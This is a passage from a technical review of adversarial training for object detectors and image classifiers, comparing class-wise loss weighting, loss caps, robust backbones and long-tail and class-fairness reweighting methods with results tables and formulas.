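| VOC | MTD-fast | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| VOC | Joint loss, no cap | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 16.5 |
| VOC | Capped by task | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 |
| VOC | Object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| VOC | Class-wise | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |
| COCO | None | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
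| COCO | MTD-fast | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| COCO | Capped by task | 18.2 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| COCO | Object-wise | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| COCO | Class-wise | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

On VOC, object-wise training scored higher than class-wise training in every column, even under the class-wise attack, which only the class-wise detector was trained against. The margins are half a point or less, so the two methods are effectively tied.

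On COCO, the class weights raised mAP over object-wise training by 4.2 points under A_cls, 1.5 under A_reg and 1.8 under the class-wise attack. Better accuracy on clean images does not fully explain the gain under A_cls, because the class-wise detector kept 60 percent of its clean mAP and the object-wise detector only 47 percent. However, object-wise training had scored 3 points below MTD-fast under A_cls, so class-wise training beat MTD-fast by only 1.2 points there, and by 2.1 and 1.5 points under the other two attacks. Chen and colleagues also report a second MTD detector, without batch reuse, which scored 2.0 points lower than MTD-fast under A_cls and 0.5 points higher under the class-wise attack. The two versions of MTD can therefore differ by about as much as class-wise training differs from MTD-fast.

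Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to VOC images having fewer classes each. This explanation fits the method, but COCO also has four times as many classes as VOC and seven times as many training images, and either difference could contribute.

One result fits the explanation less well. If these methods are useful because images are crowded, capping each box's losses should also help more on COCO, which has more objects per image than VOC. But under A_cls, moving from the task cap to the box cap added 1.1 points on VOC and only 0.2 on COCO. A more direct test would be to train both detectors on COCO and compare them separately on images with one class and images with several.

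The team also tried class-wise training on an SSD with a different backbone, ResNet-50. On VOC it raised mAP from 7.0 to 24.4 under A_cls and from 1.6 to 25.0 under the class-wise attack. They trained no other defence on that backbone, so the result shows that adversarial training works there, but not whether the class weights help.

### How much of the gain comes from the cap

On VOC, the improvement under A_cls came from the task and box caps. The task cap raised mAP from 17.3 to 21.8 and the box cap raised it to 22.9, but the class weights lowered it to 22.4. The box cap mattered more under A_reg, where it added 3.8 points and the task cap added 2.4. The box cap also reversed the drop in accuracy on clean images that the task cap had caused.

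The size of the cap makes a large difference too. Chen and colleagues varied it in task-capped training on VOC, with the same cap on both losses:

| Cap | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 | 18.3 |
| 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| None | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 16.5 |

A low cap stops the training attack early, which leaves the detector more accurate on clean images but less robust to the class-wise attack. In the last two rows, the clean scores of the detectors trained with a cap of 8 and with no cap differ by 12.6 points. This is odd, because losses reach a higher cap less often, so one would expect the two detectors to be similar. Either the cap has an effect that the paper does not explain, or results vary a good deal from one training run to the next. If they do,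 a half-point difference between object-wise and class-wise training is not evidence that either is better.

These scores come from the VOC 2007 test set, so the team seems to have picked the cap of 6 using the same images as in the main comparison. That may have given the capped methods a small advantage over MTD-fast.

A ranking based on A_cls alone would also mislead. With caps of 2 on the classification loss and 6 on the box-regression loss, task-capped training scored 22.6 under A_cls, slightly above class-wise training, without any class weights. But it scored only 14.6 under the class-wise attack. A detector trained on A_cls alone scored 23.6 under A_cls, higher than all of the team's own methods, but 33.4 under A_reg, 3.3 points below class-wise training.

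### A comparison with plain training

The 2021 paper compares class-wise training mainly with MTD and with its own simpler variants. Class-wise training beat the uncapped joint loss by 5.1 points under A_cls, but the cap could explain the whole gain. The attacks were also fairly weak, with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget.

Li and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) trained class-wise and plain detectors themselves and attacked both with 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the budget. They tested SSD and Faster R-CNN on VOC, again with a budget of 8, and repeated the experiment with a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table gives mAP.

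| Detector | Backbone pre-training | Training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Ordinary | Plain | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD | Ordinary | Class-wise | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | Plain | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | Class-wise | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| SSD | Adversarial | Plain | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 24.7 |
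| SSD | Adversarial | Class-wise | 57.4 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 26.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | Plain | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | Class-wise | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |

With ordinary backbones, class-wise training beat ordinary adversarial training by less than a point on SSD. On Faster R-CNN it did slightly worse under two of the three attacks. It scored a point lower under the class-wise attack, where it should have had the greatest advantage. Its accuracy on clean images was lower in all four pairs, by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

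Class-wise training did best on SSD with the adversarially trained backbone, where it gained 2.5 points under A_cls and 1.4 under the class-wise attack. But it gained only 0.1 under A_reg, and Faster R-CNN showed no such benefit. Over the other nine comparisons under attack, class-wise training averaged 0.1 points below plain training. Li and colleagues report one score for each detector, so the SSD result could be a real effect specific to that detector or chance variation between runs.

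Poor replication does not seem to explain why the advantage disappeared. Li and colleagues' class-wise SSD with an ordinary backbone did about as well under the stronger attacks as the original did under the weaker ones (21.0 against 22.4 under A_cls, and 38.5 against 36.7 under A_reg). The baseline changed most. Plain training scored 20.7 under A_cls, compared with 17.3 for the uncapped joint loss in 2021, even though the newer test was harder. Longer training may partly explain the higher baseline, since Li and colleagues trained SSD for 240 epochs, while the 2021 team had made its last cut to the learning rate by the 20th.

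The 2021 claim that class-wise training beats MTD holds up. In the newer experiments, class-wise training scored higher than MTD in all twelve comparisons under attack, by 0.8 points on average. But plain training also beat MTD in ten of the twelve, so MTD was an easy baseline to beat, although it was a natural choice in 2021 as the leading published defence.

The newer experiments may have left out the cap. Li and colleagues write the class-wise loss as a weighted sum of the losses on each object, with no cap on any of them. If their code follows that formula, they tested the class weights alone, and no one has compared the cap, which accounted for most of the improvement in the 2021 results, with a well-trained plain baseline. The formula may just be shorthand, though, since their formula for MTD also differs from the original method. It takes the larger of the two losses for each object,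 whereas the original compares two perturbed copies of the whole image.

### A robust backbone helps much more

Developers usually start with a backbone that has learned to classify ImageNet photographs, then train the whole detector on VOC or COCO. Earlier defences used ordinary backbones and added adversarial training only at the second stage. Li and colleagues argue that this is too late, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are small.

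Their recipe starts with an adversarially trained backbone and then trains the detector on attacked images, with the backbone's learning rate set to a tenth of its normal value. On Faster R-CNN, it raised mAP under A_cls by 13.2 points with plain training and 13.1 with class-wise training. Accuracy on clean images also rose by about 11 points.

To find out which part of the recipe mattered, they changed one setting at a time on Faster R-CNN with plain training:

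| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SGD | Normal | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary | AdamW | Normal | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial | SGD | Normal | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | Zero | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | Normal | 54.2 | 21.2 |

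(The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters. SGD and AdamW are two common ones.)

Replacing the backbone accounts for 10 of the 13.2 points. The detector scored 30.0 even when the backbone stayed frozen throughout detector training, so most of the robustness came from what the backbone had learned on ImageNet. With AdamW at the normal learning rate (last row), the score fell to 21.2, and training seems to have overwritten most of what the backbone had learned.

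Most of the differences between class-wise and plain training are no larger than the effect of changing the optimiser or the length of training. With an ordinary backbone, switching the optimiser changed mAP under A_cls by a point, and doubling the length of training under the full recipe lowered it by a point.

Li and colleagues estimate that adversarially training a backbone on ImageNet takes three or four times as long as ordinary training, although developers can download backbones that others have already trained. With an ordinary backbone, the detector's robustness levelled off well below the recipe's results, even after the detector was trained for ten times as long.

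### Would the COCO result survive?

These objections to the 2021 paper have a good answer. The paper never claimed that class weights help much on VOC, the only dataset used in the comparison with plain training, so its claims would have led us to expect a tie there.

Li and colleagues' experiments on COCO used only plain training. Their appendices add results for other learning rates, training attacks and backbones, but include no class-wise detector trained on COCO. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey with its own benchmark, tested SSDs trained with several defences, including MTD and class-wise training, and concluded that they gave some protection on VOC but limited protection on COCO. It used 20 attack steps in training for the PGD-based methods and ten for class-wise training, so it does not isolate the effect of the class weights either.

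Some indirect evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who ran the class-wise attack on their plainly trained COCO detectors with a budget of 4. If plain training had left outnumbered classes vulnerable, an attack that gives those classes more weight should have lowered mAP sharply, because mAP counts every class equally. The table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5 for detectors with adversarially trained backbones.

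| Detector | Clean | A_cls | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

The class-wise attack did slightly more damage than A_cls to two detectors and clearly less to the third. This is slight evidence against the idea that plain training neglects outnumbered classes on COCO. It is far from conclusive, because A_cls leaves out the box-regression loss as well as the class weights. An attack on the total loss without class weights would be a better comparison.

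The 4.2-point gain on COCO is therefore still the best evidence for class weights, and no one appears to have refuted it. But it comes from one training run per method, under an attack with large steps, and without a plain baseline. On VOC, a stronger baseline removed nearly all of class-wise training's lead. I would not be surprised if the same happened on COCO, though the method has a better chance there because images contain more classes.

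By contrast, there is good evidence that a robust backbone helps on COCO. With plain training, the backbone raised mAP under A_cls from 18.6 to 25.5 for Faster R-CNN, from 17.7 to 25.2 for FCOS and from 18.4 to 27.7 for DN-DETR.

### Why older tables need care

Results for a defence called RobustDet show that a weak attack can make a detector look far more robust than it is. Dong and colleagues reported that RobustDet scored 42.4 on VOC under the class-wise attack, more than twice the 19.9 for class-wise training. When Li and colleagues attacked the released model with the same budget but smaller steps, it scored 1.0. Its score under A_cls fell from 41.5 to 0.7. An SSD with no defence scored slightly higher, at 1.4 and 1.3 respectively.

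RobustDet keeps several sets of image filters and blends them differently for clean and attacked images. A small network, the discriminator, sets the blend for each image. Dong and colleagues knew that an attacker might fool the discriminator, so they trained it to separate clean and attacked images clearly. But Li and colleagues found that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations, and that an attack could evade it by taking several small steps.

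RobustDet's clean score of 75.4 might have been a warning, because it was only 2.1 points below that of an undefended SSD, whereas class-wise training had lowered the clean score by about 24 points. Class-wise training did not collapse when attacks used smaller steps, so the old results exaggerated the robustness of some defences far more than others.

Tables that combine results from different papers are a separate problem. Dong and colleagues compared class-wise scores copied from the 2021 paper with MTD scores that came mostly from Zhang and Wang's original experiments. In their table, MTD leads class-wise training by 6.7 points under A_cls. When Chen and colleagues tested both methods themselves, class-wise training was 0.3 points ahead of MTD-fast.

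The scores under DAG, an older attack that pushes detections towards wrong labels, are even harder to compare. Class-wise training leads MTD by almost 22 points in the combined table, but it led MTD-fast by only 1.7 in the 2021 paper. The two teams' versions of the attack clearly differed in strength, since an undefended SSD scored 29.1 under one and 4.9 under the other.

### Work from 2026

Neither of two recent studies of robust detectors tested class weights again. Lébé and colleagues used MTD as their example of adversarial training and reported only mAP. They also limited the total size of the perturbation, measured as the sum of squared changes to all pixels, so their scores are not comparable with those above.

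Their experiments suggest that whether a detector uses batch normalisation matters more than class weights. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of images. An MTD detector trained without it scored 16.8 under A_cls and 64.1 on clean images, against 7.5 and 46.6 for one trained with it. The two may also have used different optimisers, so batch normalisation may not explain the whole difference. The SSD in the 2021 experiments used batch normalisation, which may have held back every method in that comparison.

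Winter and colleagues describe class-wise training in their review of defences but leave it out of their experiments on mixing training attacks, where the choice of attack had a large effect. They trained YOLOv3, another one-stage detector, only on OSFD, an attack that distorts the features the network extracts. Its mAP was 53.5 under the strongest version of EBAD, an attack that changes labels. When they replaced a quarter of the training images with EBAD images, that figure rose to 64.8, while mAP under OSFD fell by only 0.2 points.

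## Reweighting by class frequency

Class-wise training gives every class in an image the same weight, but a class that appears in few images still gets little training. Researchers have addressed this dataset-level imbalance separately for detectors without attacks and for image classifiers under attack. Most remedies show rare classes to the model more often or give them more weight in the loss.

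### Weights and sampling

The simplest remedy is to weight each object by the inverse of its class's count. Gaba (2025), in *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning*, scales the weights so that they average 1 across the $C$ classes:

$$w_c=C\cdot\frac{1/n_c}{\sum_{k}1/n_k}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of training objects in class $c$. With 900 cars and 100 cows, each car has a weight of 0.2 and each cow 1.8, so each class has a total weight of 180. Gaba applied these weights within groups of similarly common classes. The weights, together with other changes to the groups, raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN on LVIS from 24.0 to 24.5.

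Inverse weights become extreme when class counts differ widely. An object from a class of 10 counts 10,000 times as much as one from a class of 100,000. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a less extreme formula, $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^{n_c})$, which assumes that each extra example of a class adds less information than the one before. With $\beta=0.9999$, the ratio between these two classes falls from 10,000 to about 1,000.

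Repeat-factor sampling, which Gupta and colleagues introduced with LVIS, leaves the loss alone and repeats images instead. If a fraction $f_c$ of the training images contain class $c$, its repeat factor is

$$r_c=\max\left(1,\sqrt{t/f_c}\right)$$

with $t$ usually set to 0.001. Each image takes the largest factor among its classes. LVIS has about 100,000 training images, so an image containing a class that appears in only ten of them would be used about 3.2 times per pass through the data. The people and cars in that image are repeated too, which limits how far the method can even out the classes.

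At this threshold, the method would have no effect on VOC, where the rarest class, sheep, appears in 2.5 percent of images. It would probably have no effect on COCO either, since even toasters appear in 0.2 percent of images.

### Why frequent classes push rare ones down

A detector's classifier has a separate output for each class. An object labelled "car" is a positive example for the car output and a negative example for every other output, including cow. If the cow output gives an object probability $p$, training raises the cow score with strength $1-p$ when the object is a cow and lowers it with strength $p$ when it is not.

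Suppose that training uses 900 cars and 100 cows, and the cow output starts at 0.5 for every object. The cow examples push this output up with a total strength of 50, while the car examples push it down with a total strength of 450. Training can therefore reduce the loss quickly by lowering the cow score for every object, including the cows. On LVIS, which has about 1.3 million training objects, a class with ten objects has about 130,000 negative examples for every positive one, not counting background boxes.

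Equalization Loss v2 (EQL v2), the method of Tan and colleagues, corrects this imbalance for each class separately. During training, it keeps a running ratio $g_c$ of the total upward push on a class's output to the total downward push. It then multiplies the next upward gradients by $q_c$ and the next downward gradients by $r_c$ (here a weight, not a repeat factor):

$$q_c=1+\alpha\left(1-f(g_c)\right),\qquad r_c=f(g_c),\qquad f(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(g-\mu)}}$$

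Tan and colleagues set $\alpha=4$, $\gamma=12$ and $\mu=0.8$. In the example, the cow output starts with a ratio of 50/450, or 0.11, which makes $q$ almost 5 and $r$ almost zero. The running totals use the weighted gradients, so the ratio rises and the correction weakens. If the predictions stayed at 0.5, $q$ would settle at about 3.2 and $r$ at about 0.45. The car output has a ratio of 9, so both its weights stay at 1.

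| Push on the cow output | Up, from cows | Down, from cars | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 50 | 450 | 0.11 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |
| EQL v2, once settled | 160 | 203 | 0.78 |

Inverse-frequency weights balance the two pushes here only because there are two classes. With 20 classes of equal total weight, each output would have 19 times as much negative weight as positive. Inverse-frequency weights also stay fixed as the model learns, whereas EQL v2 adjusts its weights. If the model learned to give cars a cow probability of only 0.05, the cars would push the cow output down with a strength of only 45, and EQL v2 would apply almost no reweighting.

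Tan and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. They used Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, without repeat-factor sampling. Reducing the downward gradients raised rare-class AP from 1.9 to 7.3, and strengthening the upward ones raised it to 14.9. AP on frequent classes barely changed, from 28.3 to 28.6. Training an ordinary model three times as long brought rare-class AP to only 2.0, so undertraining was not the main problem.

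### Results without an attack

Equalized Focal Loss (EFL) adapts the idea to one-stage detectors, which must score a very large number of background boxes. Li, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Equalized Focal Loss for Dense Long-Tailed Object Detection*, start from focal loss, which reduces the loss on examples the model already gets right. In slightly simplified form, their loss is

$$-\frac{\gamma_c}{2}(1-p)^{\gamma_c}\log p,\qquad \gamma_c=2+8(1-g_c)$$

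where $p$ is now the probability of the correct answer and $g_c$ is the gradient ratio, kept between 0 and 1. A well-balanced class has $\gamma_c=2$, which gives ordinary focal loss. For a class with a ratio near zero, $\gamma_c$ is 10. Compared with focal loss, an example with $p=0.1$ then costs about twice as much and one with $p=0.5$ only 2 percent as much, so training on rare classes concentrates on the hardest examples.

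The table gives their results on LVIS. Every detector already used repeat-factor sampling, so the gains are beyond what that sampling achieves alone. Seesaw Loss is another reweighting method.

| Detector | Loss | Rare | Common | Frequent | Rare-to-frequent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 14.7 | 22.2 | 30.5 | 15.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | EQL v2 | 16.4 | 23.9 | 31.2 | 14.8 |
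| Faster R-CNN | Seesaw Loss | 17.5 | 25.3 | 31.5 | 14.0 |
| One-stage | Focal loss | 14.3 | 23.8 | 32.7 | 18.4 |
| One-stage | EFL | 20.2 | 26.1 | 32.4 | 12.2 |

EFL cut the gap by a third but lowered AP on frequent classes by 0.3 points relative to its own baseline. The methods look slightly better in a later comparison by Meng, Dai and colleagues (2023), *Learning from Rich Semantics and Coarse Locations for Long-tailed Object Detection*. It gives EQL v2 a rare-class AP of 17.5 and lists EFL as a Faster R-CNN result, which would mean that EFL raises frequent-class AP from 30.5 to 32.4.

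The limit on detections per image may account for some of the gains. The EQL v2 and EFL experiments both kept 300 detections per image, and Dave and colleagues showed that this limit lowers AP mainly for rare classes. A loss that makes the detector more confident about rare classes could keep more of their detections within the limit without improving recognition.

The gap between rare and common classes is sometimes easier to narrow. On Open Images, which has 500 classes, Tan and colleagues compared the rarest 100 classes with the most common 100. With its ordinary loss, Faster R-CNN scored 26.3 on the rare group and 52.6 on the common one. With EQL v2, it scored 48.6 and 55.8. More data also helps. Meng and colleagues added ImageNet pictures without box annotations, and their Faster R-CNN scored 27.6 on rare LVIS classes and 32.9 on frequent ones, a smaller gap than any loss in the table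 achieved.

The results on COCO are less encouraging. Li, Yao and colleagues tried three strengths of EFL there and scored between 42.2 and 42.4, compared with 42.3 for focal loss. They consider COCO balanced enough for one setting to suit every class. They report no per-class results, so EFL could have raised AP for some classes and lowered it for others without changing the average.

### Adversarial training of classifiers on uneven data

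To study how class frequency affects robustness to adversarial attack, researchers discard images from CIFAR-10 so that its classes differ in size. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the most common class has 5,000 images and the rarest has 100. They call such data long-tailed, with common "head" classes and rare "tail" classes.

Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training on this data reduces clean accuracy more for tail classes than for head classes. Head classes were even more robust than after training on the full, balanced dataset, probably because uncertain predictions tend to go to these classes. They then added standard rebalancing methods to adversarial training. The table gives accuracy over all classes on clean images, under PGD and under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that needs no tuning.

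| Rebalancing method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| Resampling | 58.6 | 25.1 | 24.3 |
| Gentler frequency weights | 64.3 | 34.5 | 29.0 |
| Rescaled classifier at test time | 73.8 | 39.1 | 28.2 |
| Score offset in training | 74.5 | 32.5 | 30.6 |
| Score offset at test time | 74.3 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Resampling made the classifier worse on every measure, perhaps because it overfitted to the few tail images it saw repeatedly. Frequency weights seemed to add 5 points of robustness under PGD, but less than 1 point remained under AutoAttack. Rescaling the classifier seemed to add almost 10 points, but none of that gain was real robustness. Very large scores make the gradient vanish, and very small ones make PGD move in nearly the same direction at every step, so both weaken the attack without making the model more robust.

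The score offset, also called balanced softmax, worked best. In training, it adds $\log n_c$ to the score of each class $c$. With 900 cars and 100 cows in the training set, scores that are equal before the offset give a cow only a 10 percent probability, so the model must learn to score cows higher. Removing the offset at test time leaves those higher scores in place. Subtracting the offset from the scores of an ordinarily trained model worked almost as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from moving the boundary between classes.

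Wu and colleagues also tested the rebalanced loss in the attack, in the model update and in both. Using it in the update had the larger effect, and putting the frequency weights only in the attack reduced robustness. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm for detectors also applies its class weights only in the attack.

Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, combines the score offset with a classifier unaffected by the size of its inputs. It reached 32.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28.2 for plain adversarial training. In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) argued that RoBal's robustness comes mainly from weak gradients, which an attacker can restore by multiplying the scores by a constant. But their replacement, REAT, beat RoBal by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack, and RoBal did better in another team's later test (28.9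 against 27.1).

REAT is based on the observation that attacks on a classifier trained on imbalanced data mostly make it mislabel images as head classes. It reweights the attack loss to spread these mistakes more evenly across classes. However, the printed formula multiplies an image's whole loss by a single number, which cannot change the sign of any gradient and so should not affect PGD. The code may do more than the formula shows.

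*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) identifies the score offset as a critical part of RoBal. Its simpler method, AT-BSL, adds the offset to ordinary adversarial training and uses data augmentation to make the training images more varied, which improved robustness significantly. *TAET* (2025) instead splits training into two stages, first stabilising the model and then evening out its performance across classes.

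The most recent method, RobustLT, changes the perturbation budget. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give rarer classes a larger budget in training:

$$\epsilon_c=(1-\alpha)\epsilon+\alpha\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_c}}{\sum_k P_k\sqrt{\log K_k}}$$

Here $K_c$ is the size of the most common class divided by the size of class $c$, and $P_k$ is the share of training images in class $k$. The average budget stays at $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=8$, an imbalance ratio of 50 and RobustLT's setting of $\alpha=0.3$, the budget ranges from 5.6 for the most common class to about 12.9 for the rarest. A larger budget for a rare class moves the decision boundary away from that class, which offsets the effect of the common classes. RobustLT also raises all the budgets gradually from zero, usually over the first 80 percent of training on CIFAR-10.

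RobustLT was added to several existing methods. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at an imbalance ratio of 100. The tail is the eight rarest classes, and the head scores are derived from the published averages.

| Base method | Head, without → with RobustLT | Tail, without → with RobustLT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.4 → 81.2 | 10.9 → 13.7 |
| RoBal | 71.3 → 65.4 | 18.5 → 26.9 |
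| REAT | 74.1 → 68.2 | 14.3 → 21.2 |
| AT-BSL | 69.1 → 67.1 | 26.4 → 32.3 |
| TAET | 57.8 → 55.0 | 20.3 → 24.5 |

AT-BSL and RobustLT together halve the gap, from 72 points to 35, and triple the accuracy on tail classes. Class frequency does not explain all of the remaining gap, because the two head classes are aeroplanes and cars, and cars are the most robust class even when every class has the same number of images.

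The gains also depend on the network. At a ratio of 50, RobustLT raised AT-BSL's tail accuracy by 7.4 points on a large network but by only 1.1 on ResNet-50, a common backbone for detectors. Most of the large network's improvement remained under AutoAttack, with a gain of 2.9 points over all classes, compared with 4.1 under PGD.

### What might carry over to robust detectors

No published study appears to have used dataset-wide frequency weights to adversarially train a detector. Chen and colleagues count only the boxes in each image. Predictions about the effect of dataset-wide weights therefore have to combine results from undefended detectors and robust classifiers.

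The push from negative examples should carry over to adversarial training, because it comes from the form of the loss and exists with or without an attack. EQL v2 may suit adversarial training better than fixed weights, since an attack changes which mistakes the model makes and EQL v2 measures their effect directly. Rebalancing was found to work better in the model update than in the attack, but this may carry over less well to detectors. A classifier's training image has one label, whereas a detector's image can contain several classes that compete for the same perturbation, so weights in the attack can have more effect.

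Score offsets will probably help detectors less than classifiers. A classifier must choose one label, so raising every cow score can correct some images of cows that it had mislabeled. AP depends on how a detector ranks its cow detections, and adding the same amount to every cow score leaves that ranking unchanged. An offset used in training could still improve the features the model learns, but the classifier results provide little evidence of that.

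Larger budgets for rare classes are hard to apply when classes share an image. If a cow stands in front of a car, the same pixels cannot have a budget of 12.9 for the cow and 5.6 for the car. Developers could set the budget by image, which would work for the many VOC images that contain only one class. They could also set it by region, but no one seems to have tested this.

A more basic problem is that class frequency explains little of the uneven robustness on VOC. Inverse-frequency weighting would give buses and cows almost the same weight, although detectors are far more robust on buses. It would also reduce the influence of chairs, which are common but have low robustness.

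## Reweighting by class difficulty

Another approach is to measure how well each class withstands attacks during training and give more weight to the least robust classes, regardless of how many objects they have. Researchers developed the main methods on image classifiers, mostly using CIFAR-10, whose classes are equally common. They usually report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly.

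Several of these methods build on TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty on how far an attack can change the model's predictions. A developer can help a weak class by giving it more weight in either term, or by training on its images with a larger perturbation budget.

### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues proposed the first of these methods, Fair Robust Learning (FRL). It sets a tolerance $\tau$, usually 5 or 7 points, and aims to keep the standard error and boundary error of every class within that distance of the average. Training starts from a classifier that is already robust. The program repeatedly measures both errors on 300 held-out images per class and adjusts an extra weight for each:

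$$\phi_c\leftarrow\phi_c+\alpha\left(\text{error}_c-\text{average error}-\tau\right)$$

Reweighting did little to help with boundary errors. Giving deer up to 4.5 times the normal weight on this error reduced it, but the classifier then mislabelled more clean images of deer. Training on deer with a larger perturbation budget reduced the boundary error without this side effect. A second version of FRL therefore raises the budget for weak classes, up to a limit of 16.

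On CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 8, plain adversarial training had an average robust accuracy of 43.6 percent and a worst-class accuracy of 17.3 percent. Class weights alone changed these to 42.4 and 26.7, larger budgets alone to 48.1 and 24.5, and the two together to 47.3 and 30.5. The rise in the average is less impressive given that TRADES with a strong penalty reached 50.7 without any class weights, though its worst-class accuracy was 22.4.

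### Worst-class training

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, aim to lower the loss of whichever class is doing worst. Their method keeps a running total of each class's loss under attack on held-out images and turns the totals into weights:

$$w_c^t=\frac{\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}L_c^i\right)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K}\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}L_k^i\right)},\qquad \theta^t=\theta^{t-1}-\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_k^t\,\nabla_\theta L_k^{\text{train}}$$

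Here $L_c^i$ is the held-out loss of class $c$ after epoch $i$, $\lambda$ is the learning rate, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights react. The entry $k=0$ is the average loss over all classes, which takes a share of the total weight as if it were another class.

Suppose cats, dogs and cars have losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 in every epoch, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Each class starts with a third of the weight. After ten epochs, cats would have 50 percent of the weight, dogs 33 and cars 17, counting each class's share of the average. After 50 epochs, cats would have 90 percent. In practice, the loss on cats should fall as their weight grows, which slows the shift.

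The choice of $\eta$ determines how much average accuracy the worst class costs. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Setting | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no class weights | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| $\eta=0.01$ | 47.7 | 22.6 |
| $\eta=0.05$ | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| $\eta=0.1$ | 46.0 | 30.1 |
| $\eta=0.5$ | 44.0 | 31.1 |

Going from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 5.5 points to the worst class and lowers average accuracy by 0.6 points, while going from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only one point to the worst class and lowers average accuracy by two.

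### Calibrated budgets

FRL gives weak classes larger budgets, but Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, found that this can lower those classes' robust accuracy. They trained eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with budgets from 2 to 16 and tested them all at 8. For the easy classes, robust accuracy rose with the training budget throughout. For birds, cats and deer, it fell once the budget exceeded 8, at least around epochs 101 to 120, when the classifiers performed best. Near the end of training, larger budgets helped these classes too by reducing overfitting, which the team suggests is why FRL works.

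Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) adjusts the budget and the TRADES penalty separately for each class during training. It also averages the model's parameters across epochs, because worst-class accuracy is unstable. Worst-class accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while average accuracy changed by less than one. In one run of plain adversarial training, the classifier's average accuracy was 53.2 and its worst-class accuracy 23.5 at epoch 108, compared with 52.6 and 28.1 at epoch 110. Stopping two epochs later raised worst-class accuracy by 4.6 points, about as much as some fairness methods do.

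### Taking weight from similar classes

The next method, distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), also takes into account which classes the model confuses. *DAFA* reports that cats had the lowest robust accuracy in a classifier trained on cats and four other animals, but the highest in one trained on cats and four non-animal classes. Across CIFAR-10, classes close to the others tended to be less robust, whereas variety within a class was not clearly related to robustness. In the two-class model of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the difficulty comes from variety within a class.

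DAFA shifts weight from easier classes to harder ones, and shifts more between classes that the model confuses. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. The weight of class $i$ is

$$W_i=1+\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\begin{cases}p_i(j)\,p_j(j)&\text{if }p_i(i)<p_j(j)\\-p_j(i)\,p_i(i)&\text{if }p_i(i)>p_j(j)\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the shift. A three-class example with $\lambda=1$ and a normal budget of 8 shows the effect:

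| True class | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of car | Weight | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 10.6 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 6.6 |

Cats gain 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 from dogs and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from cars. Dogs also gain 0.09 from cars, but they end up with a weight below 1 despite being the second-hardest class.

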